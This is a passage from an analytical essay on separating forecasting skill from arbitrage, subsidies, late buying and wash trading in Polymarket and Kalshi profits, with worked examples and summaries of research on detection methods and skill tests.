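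Let d be the chance that both legs lose and e the chance that both pay. The expected profit per pair, in dollars, is 0.14 − d + e. The difference between the two platforms' chances of Yes is d − e. If both prices are accurate, the 14-cent gap reflects only the difference in terms, so d − e is 0.14 and the expected profit is zero.

If the filter deducts $140 because the pair looks like a complete set, the trader's reward in the bad case is −$1,000. Excluding the pair's whole result, gain or loss, avoids penalizing the trader twice and suits pairs whose terms don't plausibly differ, but it can also exclude the result of a forecast. A trader who has read both texts and puts d at 5% and e at zero expects to make $90 on the 1,000 pairs by predicting better than the market how the contracts will settle. The riskless-part calculation correctly deducts nothing for a pair like this one, because the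 smallest payout is zero.

A wide gap is a useful warning that the questions differ. *When confirmation isn't departure*, a post by the data company Specula, follows the two Federal Reserve contracts in the table. Kalshi's contract depended on the Senate confirming Kevin Warsh, and Polymarket's depended on Jerome Powell leaving the post. The prices were less than 8 points apart on 12 May 2026, when most traders expected both events by the deadline. On the final Friday evening, the Yes price on Polymarket fell from 89% to about 7% in four hours as people read the terms.

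A hedge between logically linked contracts can still fail. For the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket's contract paid once three news networks had called the race for the same candidate, with the inauguration as a fallback (Fortune, 2024). Kalshi's contract paid on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's Yes as a subset of Polymarket's, so a trader could hedge by buying Trump Yes on Polymarket and Trump No on Kalshi. Before the networks' calls, this pair offered about 3 cents on average and up to 7. But they acknowledge that the networks could call the race against a candidate who then takes office, in which case neither leg pays. The position is therefore only nearly riskless, and a filter that recorded it as riskless would be wrong in rare but very expensive cases.

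### Contracts priced just below a dollar

The money in a cross-platform hedge usually stays there until settlement, because a trader can't merge shares from two exchanges. A pair that costs 97 cents and pays in nine months is therefore much like a single contract at 97 cents that nobody doubts. In both cases, part of the profit is payment for waiting. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price of a contract as

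P = E[X] × D(τ), with D(τ) = e^(−rτ).

E[X] is the expected payoff, which for a yes/no contract equals the probability. D(τ) is the value today of a certain dollar that arrives after time τ, and r is the return traders require for waiting, which covers interest and the risk that the platform fails or settles wrongly. For months in 2025, a No share on whether Jesus Christ would return that year cost about 96 cents. Few buyers believed the event had a 4% chance of happening, but they wanted to earn about 4% for tying up their money.

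To estimate the discount, Gebele and Matthes needed contracts with almost no remaining doubt. They took Polymarket contracts that had been open for at least two weeks, in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days running and didn't later reverse sharply. They left out markets that allow conversion. For each length of time to settlement, they then used the highest prices or those close to the highest, since these should contain the least doubt. A price P with τ days to go gives an annual return of

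P^(−365/τ) − 1,

which they call the annualised settlement wedge. It was positive at every horizon. It fell steeply over the first 20 days or so, levelled off, then rose to a hump at around 230 to 260 days. The high short-term values come largely from the arithmetic of annualising. A share bought at 99.9 cents one day before payment earns a tenth of a cent, which annualises to 44%.

A 97-cent contract that settles in nine months earns 3 cents if it wins, or 3.1%, which is about 4.1% a year. Long-term US Treasury yields were above 5% in May 2026, according to *When confirmation isn't departure*. Someone who required 5% a year would pay at most 96.4 cents for a certain dollar in nine months. A sponsor should use the yield on a nine-month Treasury bill on the day of purchase as the benchmark, because a long bond's yield also reflects what investors expect years ahead. Even a 1% chance of losing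 cuts the expected return on the contract to about 2.8% a year.

The discount also makes markets look less calibrated than they are. If contracts at 97 cents win 99.9% of the time, a reader who takes the price as a probability will think traders are too cautious. For contracts at 90 cents or more, Gebele and Matthes measured how quickly the gap between outcomes and prices grows as time to settlement increases. They then divided each price by its estimated discount and measured the gap's growth again.

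| Discount curve | Average wedge | Extra gap per 90 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 cents | – |
| From the highest prices | 3.06% | 0.8 cents | 48% |
| From the 0.1 percentile of returns | 4.36% | 0.6 cents | 60% |
| From the 0.5 percentile of returns | 6.89% | 0.2 cents | 88% |

Estimating the curves on one set of events and applying them to another gave similar reductions, of 56% to 93%. The adjustment reduced calibration error by 20% for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, compared with about 1% for those in their last 30 days. The adjustment improved the Brier score by less than 1% at every horizon, because most of that score comes from real uncertainty about events.

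Their selection rule may exaggerate the discount. It drops contracts that later reversed, which removes some favourites that lost, so the remaining contracts will look underpriced even if traders judged the risk correctly at the time. They acknowledge that remaining doubt about the outcome biases the estimated discount upwards. The evidence that a discount exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

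### Waiting, late buying and real forecasts

Three traders can profit from near-certain contracts for different reasons. One buys at 97 cents when everyone agrees on the outcome, and earns 3 cents for waiting nine months to be paid. Another buys after the outcome is public but before the platform settles the contract. A third buys a favourite at 90 cents because they think it has a 96% chance, and earns 6 cents on average if that is correct. Only the third has made a forecast, although all three will build up long winning records.

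Gebele and Matthes also looked for the late purchases. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the railway station in Kostyantynivka, a Ukrainian city, by 31 August 2025. Russia didn't, and the contract settled No the next morning. Between the deadline and settlement, holders who wanted their money at once sold No shares at 99.9 cents to buyers who were willing to wait. Across all the markets in the search, the ten largest buyers of this kind made about $104,000 from 157,000 trades, or about 66 cents per trade, typically for waiting an hour or two.

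### Three filter rules

One possible rule, a price cap, excludes the result of anything bought above 95 cents. A second, a safe-return deduction, subtracts 4% of the purchase price a year for the time the trader held the shares. A third excludes purchases made after the result is known. The table gives the amounts per share, before fees, if the purchase wins.

| Purchase | Gain | Price cap removes | Safe return removes | Known-result rule removes |
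|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 cents, no doubt, pays in nine months | 3¢ | 3¢ | 2.9¢ | 0 |
| 99.9 cents, result public, pays in two hours | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ | Almost 0 | 0.1¢ |
| 90 cents, forecaster says 96%, pays in a month | 10¢ | 0 | 0.3¢ | 0 |
| 97 cents, forecaster says 99.5%, pays in a week | 3¢ | 3¢ | 0.1¢ | 0 |
| Polymarket No at 11 cents after Warsh's swearing-in | 89¢ | 0 | Almost 0 | 0 or 89¢ |

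The price cap is easy to apply, but it removes the fourth trader's forecast, which was worth 2.5 cents on average. It also penalises anyone who notices that a 4-cent long shot should cost 1 cent, because the natural trade is to buy No at 96 cents. Traders can easily avoid the cap, since a 94-cent contract that settles in eighteen months falls below it and returns 4.2% a year.

The safe-return deduction accounts for waiting much better, but it misses the late purchases, since two hours of interest is almost nothing. It also deducts too much from forecasters who trade in the middle of the price range. If someone pays 40 cents for a contract that has a 42% chance of paying out and settles in nine months, the deduction takes 1.2 cents of the 2-cent expected gain. Gebele and Matthes' formula can't hold for both sides of a contract, because a Yes and a No would then cost less than a dollar together,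 and on Polymarket anyone can immediately merge the pair into a dollar. A discount on the favourite makes the long shot more expensive by the same amount, and near the middle there's no clear discount on either side. The deduction should therefore apply only to purchases above, say, 90 cents.

Conversion causes another false positive because it releases most of the money in a basket of No shares before settlement. If a trader holds No shares on all but one of a market's n outcomes, only one share's worth of money stays tied up. When those n − 1 outcomes are all very unlikely, the discount on each No share shrinks to 1/(n − 1) of its usual size. With six outcomes, a 3-cent discount becomes 0.6 cents. A price of 97 cents for a No share in such a market probably reflects real doubt, and deducting 2.9 cents would take most of the gain from someone who correctly judged that the outcome wouldn't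 happen.

The known-result rule depends on deciding when a result is known. Polymarket's Yes was trading at 89 cents after Warsh had taken his oath, so a filter that used the swearing-in as the cut-off would discard the purchase of No at 11 cents, the best forecast in the table. Khamenei's death was public by 28 February 2026, but Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes traders still arguing on 3 March about whether he was "out" by the deadline. Anyone who bought during those days was forecasting the ruling. The rule also must not apply to sales, because a forecaster who bought at 60 cents and sold at 99.9 after the announcement earned nearly all of that profit before the result was known.

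Combining the rules works better than using any one of them. The filter could ignore purchases at 99 cents or more once the result is public, and deduct a safe return from other purchases above 90 cents. For the five trades in the table, this removes 2.9 cents from the first, all of the second, and at most 0.3 cents from any of the others. It still lets through a purchase at 98 cents from a seller who hasn't heard the news, which earns 2 cents within hours.

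## Payment and order records: liquidity subsidies, market-making and wash trading

In the opening example, the exchange paid the account $60 for posting quotes and $20 for holding hedged pairs. A filter can find such payments without comparing prices or matching trades, because the exchange records them. But traders who post quotes also earn money from other traders, and that income appears only in the trade and order records, mixed with the results of forecasts.

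### How the exchanges pay

As described earlier, Polymarket scores a waiting order at ((v − s)/v)² per share, where s is its distance from the midpoint and v is the largest distance allowed. An extra multiplier applies to games in progress. The reward also depends on the balance between the two sides of the book. Let Q₁ be an account's total score for bids on Yes and offers of No, and Q₂ its total for offers of Yes and bids on No. While the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, the account's score is

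Q = max(min(Q₁, Q₂), Q₁/3, Q₂/3).

An account with equal scores on both sides keeps that score, while an account that quotes only one side gets a third of its score. When the midpoint is closer to 0 or 100 cents, Q is min(Q₁, Q₂), so one-sided quotes earn nothing.

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* uses a different formula. Kalshi checks the order book once a second and finds a reference price, the level at which the best waiting orders add up to a fifth of a target depth. Orders at that price or better count in full. An order k ticks (price steps) below it counts for its size times dᵏ, where d is a discount factor that Kalshi sets. If d is 0.5, an order two ticks below the reference price counts for a quarter of its size.

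Kalshi then adds the account's share of the Yes side to its share of the No side, so quoting only one side carries no extra penalty. A snapshot counts only if both sides reach the target depth. In Kalshi's example, an account with 20% of the score in a $100 period earns $16, because 2,000 of the 10,000 snapshots didn't qualify.

Other programmes pay for trading. A Kalshi volume programme, scheduled to end on 1 September 2026, divided a pool among members in proportion to the contracts they traded at prices between 3 and 97 cents. The official notice, *Volume Incentive Program* (2025), capped the reward at half a cent per contract to help avoid distorting prices. Polymarket US, the American version of Polymarket, divides a weekly pool based on how much premium each participant paid (*Incentive Programs*).

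Polymarket's 4% annual holding payment doesn't require any trading or quoting, and both forecasters and people who hold hedged pairs receive it. Someone with 1,000 Yes shares worth 40 cents each collects about $1.33 a month. The filter should deduct that $1.33 but keep the gain or loss on the shares.

### A day of quoting without a view

Suppose an account with no opinion on the outcome quotes in a market with a $100 daily pool, a three-cent limit and a midpoint of 50 cents. It bids 49 cents for 1,000 Yes shares and 49 cents for 1,000 No shares. Each bid scores (2/3)² × 1,000, or about 444, so Q is also 444. If the other makers' scores total 4,000, the account has 10% of the total and earns $10 a day. With only the Yes bid, it would score 148 and earn $3.57 a day.

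During the day, other traders sell the maker 300 Yes and 300 No shares at 49 cents each. The maker refills its orders after each trade. The 300 pairs cost it $294, and it merges them into $300. The maker rebate adds $1.50 if takers pay Polymarket's 0.04 fee rate and the maker receives 25% of the fees.

| Income | Amount | In the payment records? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting reward | $10.00 | Yes |
| Maker rebate | $1.50 | Yes |
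| Spread on 300 pairs | $6.00 | No |
| Total | $17.50 | $11.50 of it |

A filter that deducts every recorded payment removes $11.50. The other $6 stays in the reward because it came from traders rather than the exchange. The riskless-part calculation can remove some of it, but how much depends on how the filter values shares the account already holds. If it values a Yes share at the 50-cent midpoint just before the account buys a No share at 49, the pair counts as costing 99 cents and the filter removes 1 cent instead of 2. If the second order never fills, there is no riskless pair to remove.

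Polymarket's daily earnings record splits rewards into "native" and "sponsored" amounts, and the default request returns only the native ones. In Polymarket's sample record, that would miss $2.50 of the $12.50 total. The request also requires the account's own credentials, so contest organizers must ask forecasters for access.

Recalculating the payments from the order book is a poor alternative because Polymarket's worked example doesn't follow Polymarket's own equations. The example puts a bid on Yes and an offer of No in Q₂, but the equations put both in Q₁. For the orders in the example, Q is about 111 using the example's sorting and about 92 using the equations.

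Some payments may not belong to any published programme, and a filter built from a list of public programmes would miss them. Willkie's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance from the US derivatives regulator, says exchanges should avoid secret discount codes and other one-off arrangements.

Deducting a whole payment can also be too harsh. Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* describes an auction in which market makers bid the smallest payment they would accept for meeting certain quoting requirements. A market maker who expects to lose $400 to better-informed traders while quoting will ask for at least $400. If they are paid $400 and lose $400, a filter that removes only the payment records a $400 loss, even though they broke even. Excluding both the payment and the results of the required quotes avoids this, but also discards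 any forecasting profit from those quotes.

### Subsidies that pay for information

Some subsidies reward forecasting. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula for automated market makers, so that the operator pays people for improving the price. A trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′/p),

where b sets the size of the subsidy. The amount is negative if the trader moved that price down. Suppose there are n outcomes, each starting at a price of 1/n. When the payments to successive traders are added together, the prices in between cancel and the operator's total loss is b × ln(n × final price). The final price can't exceed 1, so the operator loses at most b ln n.

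With two outcomes and b set to $100, the limit is $69.31. Suppose one trader moves the price of an event from 50% to 80%, and a second moves it to 90%:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First trader | +$47.00 | −$91.63 |
| Second trader | +$11.78 | −$69.31 |
| Operator | −$58.78 | +$160.94 |

If the event happens, all $58.78 comes from the operator's subsidy. A filter that removed every subsidy would take that money away, although both traders earned it by moving the price in the right direction. If the first trader is right that the chance is 80%, their expected profit is $19.27.

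The filter can distinguish the two kinds of subsidy by checking whether the payment would have been the same under the opposite outcome. Polymarket's $10 quoting reward would have been the same, so it pays for posting quotes. The first trader's $47 gain would have become a $91.63 loss. If the starting prices are inconsistent, the second kind of subsidy can still include a riskless gain, which the projection method described earlier removes.

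### Splitting a maker's profit

The $6 of spread income in the quoting example looks riskless only because the account bought equal numbers of Yes and No shares before the price moved. Often only one order fills. To handle this case, a filter can split the profit on each purchase into two parts:

profit = (midpoint at purchase − price paid) + (later value − midpoint at purchase).

The first part is the spread earned, and the second is the price movement that followed. The later value can be another midpoint or the final payout. Here are three purchases of 1,000 Yes shares at 49 cents, each made when the midpoint was 50 cents:

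| What happened next | Midpoint an hour later | Spread earned | Price movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 cents | +$10 | $0 | +$10 |
| The seller knew of bad news | 46 cents | +$10 | −$40 | −$30 |
| Good news arrived | 55 cents | +$10 | +$50 | +$60 |

Traders call the total a markout. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures it 30 seconds after each fill in a simulated market, to see how often makers buy just before the price falls. When the spread is one tick and prices are stable, the expected markout is half a tick, all of it earned from the spread.

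The spread partly compensates makers for purchases like the second one, so a filter that removed the spread and kept the movement would discard that compensation. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) builds on a classic model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in which makers need a spread even if they have no other costs, because some of the people they trade with know more than they do. In that model, competition narrows the spread until it just covers the makers' expected losses to those better-informed traders.

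Suppose a maker with no opinion earns $100 in spread over a month and loses $80 to price movements, for a profit of $20. A second maker who is good at forecasting trades the same number of shares, earns the same $100, and gains $30 from price movements, for a profit of $130. Removing the spread leaves −$80 and +$30, so the first maker appears to be a bad forecaster. Deducting the $20 that a maker with no opinion would have earned would be better, leaving $0 and $110.

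In a training environment, a designer can estimate this benchmark by running a scripted maker alongside the forecasters, but on a public exchange they would have to use other makers' fills in the same market. In both cases, a maker who cancels orders faster when news breaks will beat the benchmark without forecasting anything, so the comparison should use makers of similar speed.

Forecasting also affects where a maker puts its quotes. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* distinguishes a quote's centre from its width. A maker who expects the price to rise can move the centre up without widening the spread. Suppose others bid 48 cents and offer 52, and a maker who thinks the chance is 53% bids 51 and offers 55. Sellers go to the maker's 51-cent bid, while buyers still prefer the others' 52-cent offer. The maker accumulates Yes shares and expects to gain 2 cents on each.

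The split between spread and price movement depends on whose quotes set the midpoint. Without the maker's own orders, the midpoint is 50 cents, so the maker gave up 1 cent of spread and expects 3 cents of movement. With those orders included, the displayed midpoint is 51.5 cents, and the same purchase seems to earn half a cent of spread. A filter that removed that half cent would remove part of the profit from the forecast. Excluding the maker's own orders prevents this error and stops makers from placing orders just to shift the midpoint and hide spread income.

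### Who makes money on Polymarket

How useful this split is depends on how much of makers' profit comes from the spread. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders (orders to trade only at a stated price or better) on sides that won, while unsuccessful ones traded immediately against waiting orders. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), a discussion with three of the researchers, reports that about 40% of users made a profit and the top 0.1% of traders made roughly half of all gains.

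*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) similarly concludes that makers earn their money when contracts settle rather than from the spread. They tend to buy the underpriced side and hold it. In its sample, makers' positions settled in their favour 56.8% of the time. That figure alone doesn't establish a profit, because someone who paid an average of 58 cents per contract would lose money with the same record. But if the general finding is right, a filter that removes only the spread will leave most of the winning makers' profits in the reward.

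Those remaining profits could come from forecasting or from arbitrage. In an online discussion of Akey and colleagues' paper (also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*), Sam Tinnerholm, who works on tools for comparing order books, argues that much of what looks like skilled market-making on Polymarket is really arbitrage between platforms. He claims that the same question often trades at prices 3–8% apart on different platforms for hours, and that fast traders post orders on whichever platform is slower to react. He gives no data, but Gebele and Matthes also found large, lasting price gaps.

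Suppose Polymarket's midpoint is 47 cents while buyers on Kalshi are bidding 50 cents for the same contract. A maker bids 46 on Polymarket, gets filled, and immediately buys No on Kalshi for 50, so the pair costs 96 cents. If Polymarket's price then rises to 50, its records show a resting order that earned 1 cent of spread and 3 cents of price movement, as they would for a good forecast. Valuing the contract at Kalshi's 50 cents at the time of purchase counts all 4 cents as spread and none as movement.

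Akey and colleagues can't tell from their data how common this is, because the second leg takes place on another exchange. One test would be to replace Polymarket's midpoint with prices from other platforms and see how much of the winning makers' profit disappears. Akey and colleagues conclude that insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' results. They also found a modest tendency for good months to follow good months, but say this may reflect which traders remained in the sample.

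### Finding accounts that trade with each other

Payments for volume create a different incentive, which is to trade with oneself. Two accounts with the same owner can trade 1,000 contracts with each other at no risk, and under Kalshi's half-cent cap they could together have claimed as much as $10. This is profitable only if the payment exceeds the trading fees. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program*, which pays makers for trades in certain combined bets, excludes trades between two participants.

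Many Polymarket users expected a less certain reward, a new cryptocurrency that the exchange would give to active accounts. The exchange charged no fees for much of its history and didn't verify identities, which made it easier to fake trading volume. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University and Barnard College looked for fake volume in every order-book trade from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29.0 billion shares worth $15.5 billion.

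Market makers and wash traders both open and close positions quickly, so speed doesn't distinguish them. The method relies instead on who trades with whom:

1. Each wallet (a blockchain address that trades) gets an initial score, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when it falls to 0.5% of its peak or less.
2. The wallet's new score is half its initial score plus half the average score of its trading partners, weighted by volume. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds.
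3. For each market, the method looks for a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates suspected wash traders from everyone else. It chooses the one with the least spillover, meaning the share of suspects' trading that involves outsiders. If spillover is above 10% at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.
4. It flags a trade if both wallets' scores reach the threshold.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and keep it. An honest market maker also closes every position, but it trades with people who hold their shares until settlement and therefore start at 0. If those people do half their trading with the maker and half among themselves, the maker's score settles at 0.6 and theirs at 0.2, all below the threshold. A forecaster who always sells before settlement and trades only with this maker would score about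 0.8, but the filter wouldn't flag those trades because the maker's score is too low.

In a market on the Republican margin in Pennsylvania, two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed 7,291 No shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider took one of the orders. The method initially gave 32.5% of the market's 453 wallets a score of at least 0.9. After three rounds, 13.7% scored that high, and only five of those had traded with another wallet that also did. Trades among those five made up 56.8% of the shares traded in the market.

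### How reliable the estimate is

Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24.2% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the flagged share was highest in sports markets, at 45%, and lowest among the major categories in cryptocurrency markets, at 3%.

These percentages are based on share volume, which wash traders can inflate cheaply by trading contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. One contract on a Romanian presidential candidate had the fifth-highest share volume in Polymarket's history, but its traded shares were worth only $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

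The total also depends on the threshold. Applying a single threshold of 0.9 to every market flags 29.2% of shares, and applying 0.99 flags 18.0%. In the three largest markets, which concerned the 2024 presidential election and inauguration, the method flagged nothing because no threshold met the spillover limit. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of the trading in the presidential market was fake.

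Nobody has a complete list of wash trades to check against, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence of common ownership. Some wallets had sent money directly to each other. Others had similar names and trading patterns, or traded almost entirely within a group.

| Group | Wallets | Share of trading within the group that the method flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sports traders linked by money transfers | 1,028 | 99.9% |
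| Wallets with fantasy-style names | 514 | 94.4% |
| 81 parallel chains of wallets | 1,823 | 56.0% |
| Three-way trades around central wallets | 890 | 8.7% |
| One wallet that kept part of its position, plus related wallets | 1,816 | 0.0% |

The first row is strong evidence, because the transfers didn't enter the calculation. The wallets in that row traded 792 million shares and together lost only $511. A high percentage is weaker evidence for groups that the researchers found partly by looking for wallets that trade with each other, because the search itself favors a high percentage. A designer can't tell from these figures how many groups the method misses.

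The January 2026 revision by Sirolly and colleagues also compares the network method with an older algorithm, which looks for groups of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged. The network method flagged 80.5% of the volume that the older algorithm flagged. The older algorithm flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the network method flagged, partly because a single outsider's trade can break the pattern it looks for.

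The evidence on false positives is indirect. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the method flagged almost no wash trading before June 2024, and it would probably have flagged some if it often misclassified ordinary trading. This suggests that false positives were uncommon among the traders of that time. It is weaker evidence for a market dominated by honest automated traders, who could close their positions and trade mostly with each other.

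### Avoiding detection

The last row of the table shows the easiest way to avoid the filter. A wallet called monasa bought about 15,000 shares. Then, 280 times in a few hours, it sold 12,000 of them to three other wallets and bought them back. It always kept at least 3,000 shares, so its position never counted as closed under the 0.5% rule. It traded 6.7 million shares this way without being flagged.

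The three-way traders escaped detection for a different reason. Each outer wallet took part in only one round of trades. When a round failed to close, the wallet was left with an open position and an initial score of zero, which lowered the scores of the wallets around it. Sirolly and colleagues also describe a method that involves no selling. One wallet buys Yes and another buys No, the second transfers its shares to the first, and the first merges the pairs back into cash.

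They suggest replacing the initial score with something harder to evade. One option is to measure how much money a wallet ties up, and for how long, relative to the shares it trades. This ratio would be suspiciously low for monasa. Another is to compare the creation dates of wallets that trade together. Polymarket's records show that 1,811 of the wallets monasa traded with were created within 18 minutes of each other. Traders could adapt to these measures too, for example by creating wallets gradually.

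Linked wallets that take opposite sides and hold them until settlement are a more serious problem for a sponsor that rewards profit. In a baseball market, a wallet called Mazric bought 33,970 shares at 56 cents while its partner Therzia bought the other side at 44. Mazric won about $14,947 and Therzia lost the same amount. The 514 wallets in their group made a combined profit of only $1,347, but the average wallet gained or lost $17,134. If a contest rewarded the winners and ignored the losers, the owner would collect a large reward for bets that took no forecasting skill.

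The remedy is to combine all of an owner's accounts before calculating the reward. Together, Mazric and Therzia bought complete sets for exactly a dollar each, so their combined profit was zero. A sponsor can combine accounts directly if it verifies identities or creates the accounts itself for a training run. Verification doesn't stop two friends from taking opposite sides and sharing the reward, the same kind of collusion that some scoring rules permit. Counting losses in full against the account that made them removes much of the incentive, but only if the loser can't abandon the account and enter the next contest under a new name.

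## Statistical tests: telling skill from luck and from riskless trading

After a sponsor combines linked accounts and deducts the recorded payments, an account's profit can still include luck and any arbitrage that the trade-level filters missed. The sponsor can also test the account's whole record by estimating how often someone without skill would do as well, and then pay only the accounts that pass.

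### Reversing the direction of trades

Gomez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, finance researchers at London Business School and Yale, built such a test for Polymarket in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (April 2026). Their data cover 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the procedure, which keeps an account's events, markets, trade sizes, prices and times fixed and randomly reverses the direction of its trades, so that buying Yes at 40 cents becomes selling Yes at 40 cents. The p-value is the share of 10,000 simulated records with at least as much profit as the real one. Accounts with a p-value below 0.05 count as skilled winners, and those above 0.95 as unskilled losers.

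The randomisation links all the trades within one event, because someone who buys both "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" has made one forecast, not two. If a reversal applies to the whole event, an event that earned X contributes either X or −X to the simulated total:

simulated profit = ±X₁ ± X₂ ± … ± Xₙ, with each sign chosen by a coin toss.

This is a problem for a filter. Reversing the purchase of a complete set at 95 cents gives a sale at 95 cents, which loses 5 cents for certain. An arbitrageur's real record therefore consists entirely of gains, and no simulated record can beat it. Here are three invented accounts with ten settled events each:

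| Account | Results | Profit | p-value | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who buys 100 shares at 50 cents each time | 7 gains and 3 losses of $50 | $200 | 0.17 | Lucky winner |
| Arbitrageur who buys 100 complete sets at 95 cents each time | 10 gains of $5 | $50 | 0.001 | Skilled winner |
| Same arbitrageur after a filter removes 90% of the profit | 10 gains of 50 cents | $5 | 0.001 | Skilled winner |

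Only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns has ten gains out of ten, so steady riskless profit gets the lowest p-value the record allows and passes as skill. Nechepurenko also lists arbitrageurs between platforms among the traders who can appear as skilled winners. The third row matters for a sponsor that deducts arbitrage before running the test. The p-value doesn't depend on the size of the gains, so a small profit that the filter misses passes as easily as the full amount. Such a sponsor should pay in proportion to the remaining profit instead of giving a fixed prize for passing.

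Gomez-Cram and colleagues classify some accounts separately as market makers, based on how they provide liquidity. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, describes them as traders who post limit orders. *Who Aggregates Information?* uses more detailed criteria for a day of five-minute bitcoin contracts: whether an account quotes both sides, how often it opens and closes positions, whether its holdings return towards zero, how long it holds them and how large its orders are. By these criteria, 451 of 15,134 accounts were market makers. An arbitrageur who only accepts other people's offers and holds the sets until settlement doesn't fit this description and would probably stay in the skill test.

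One remedy is to run a second version of the test that reverses each leg separately. The simulated records for the arbitrageur in the table then contain large unhedged bets, so a $50 profit over ten matches is unremarkable (p-value roughly 0.4). A forecaster who makes one trade per event gets the same p-value from both versions, so a large difference suggests hedging. The second version can't replace the first, because it counts linked bets on one forecast as separate successes.

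A sponsor might instead exclude accounts whose profits look too steady. Arbitrageurs could evade that rule by adding a fairly priced $50 bet to each event, which costs nothing on average and makes the record look like ordinary forecasting.

### What the 3.14% and the 44% show

The test classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled winners. Another 29.0% were lucky winners, 61.4% unlucky losers, 6.4% unskilled losers and 0.1% market makers. Skilled winners and market makers together took over 30% of all gains. Stephanie reports in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that about 60% of lucky winners lost money on another sample of events, and that only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group. A prize for the highest profit would therefore go mostly to accounts that don't pass the test.

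The 3.14% is weak evidence by itself, because up to 5% of accounts would have a p-value below 0.05 if everyone chose sides by coin toss. The exact share depends on how many accounts had at least five events, the fewest that can produce such a p-value. Nechepurenko gives the minimum for the main analysis as ten events and LeCompte as ten trades, but the percentages seem to include accounts below that minimum, since 54,477 is about 3% of all 1.72 million accounts.

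*Whether Is Not When* (2026) corrects for luck in a similar test. It examines sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines, and separates profit on whether the event happens from profit on when. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits in at least five such sets, 7.8% passed at the 5% level, but the paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled. For profit on whether the event happens, the estimate is almost zero.

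Persistence across different events is better evidence of skill. Gomez-Cram and colleagues split the events at random into two parts, and 44% of the accounts classed as skilled on one part were also classed as skilled on the other. Nechepurenko compares this with about 10% for mutual fund managers. If lucky accounts pass the second test 5% of the time, at least 41% of the selected accounts had some lasting advantage. In *Whether Is Not When*, 22.5% of the accounts selected on earlier events passed the test on later ones, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

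But arbitrage is also a lasting advantage, perhaps the most reliable one. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, adds that the skilled accounts react to news at once and that their trades predict later prices and final outcomes. That would rule out someone who only buys complete sets, since balanced purchases don't predict prices or outcomes, but not a trader who buys on Polymarket whenever its price lags behind Kalshi's, because Polymarket's price will then tend to rise.

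The test can also miss skilled forecasters. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 60% of the time has an excellent record, but after ten equal bets, the minimum number of events, they pass only if they have won at least nine. A sponsor that paid only accounts that passed would reject about 95% of forecasters this good at that point. After 100 bets, about 62% of them would pass.

People who trade on a single event can't pass the test. Nechepurenko describes three accounts that bought contracts on Nicolás Maduro losing power in Venezuela shortly before US forces seized him in January 2026. The test classed them as lucky winners. The most profitable one appears to match a soldier whom US prosecutors charged with using classified information to make about $409,881. Gomez-Cram and colleagues use a separate rule for such accounts. It flags accounts that were opened within a week before an event,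 traded only on that event, with at least $1,000 in volume and profit, and then went inactive. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts. Newcomers who make one good bet also fit this pattern, and nobody has reported how many flags are correct.

### Forecasting accuracy and execution

Profit depends on the price as well as on being right. For shares that a trader holds until settlement,

average profit per share = share of purchases that win − average price paid.

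Della Vedova builds on this difference in *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information*, a study of 222 million trades. According to the abstract, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

The paper splits each trader's results into a directional component (whether they chose the right side) and an execution component (whether they got a good price). Someone who buys the winning side at 50 cents earns 50 cents, while someone who waits until the price is 85 cents earns only 15. Among human traders, the two components share less than 1% of their variance, so a trader's accuracy is almost no help in predicting how well they buy.

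The 49.9% accuracy is a weak measure of skill. Anyone who buys equal numbers of Yes and No shares is right exactly half the time, whether or not they make money. A forecaster who pays 20 cents a share for long shots with a 30% chance of winning is wrong 70% of the time but earns an average of 10 cents per share. The paper therefore also compares accuracy with a benchmark implied by prices, and no type of trader beats it.

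A common way to make this comparison is to treat each price as the chance of winning. If an account wins W of its bets, and bet i cost pᵢ, then

z = (W − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

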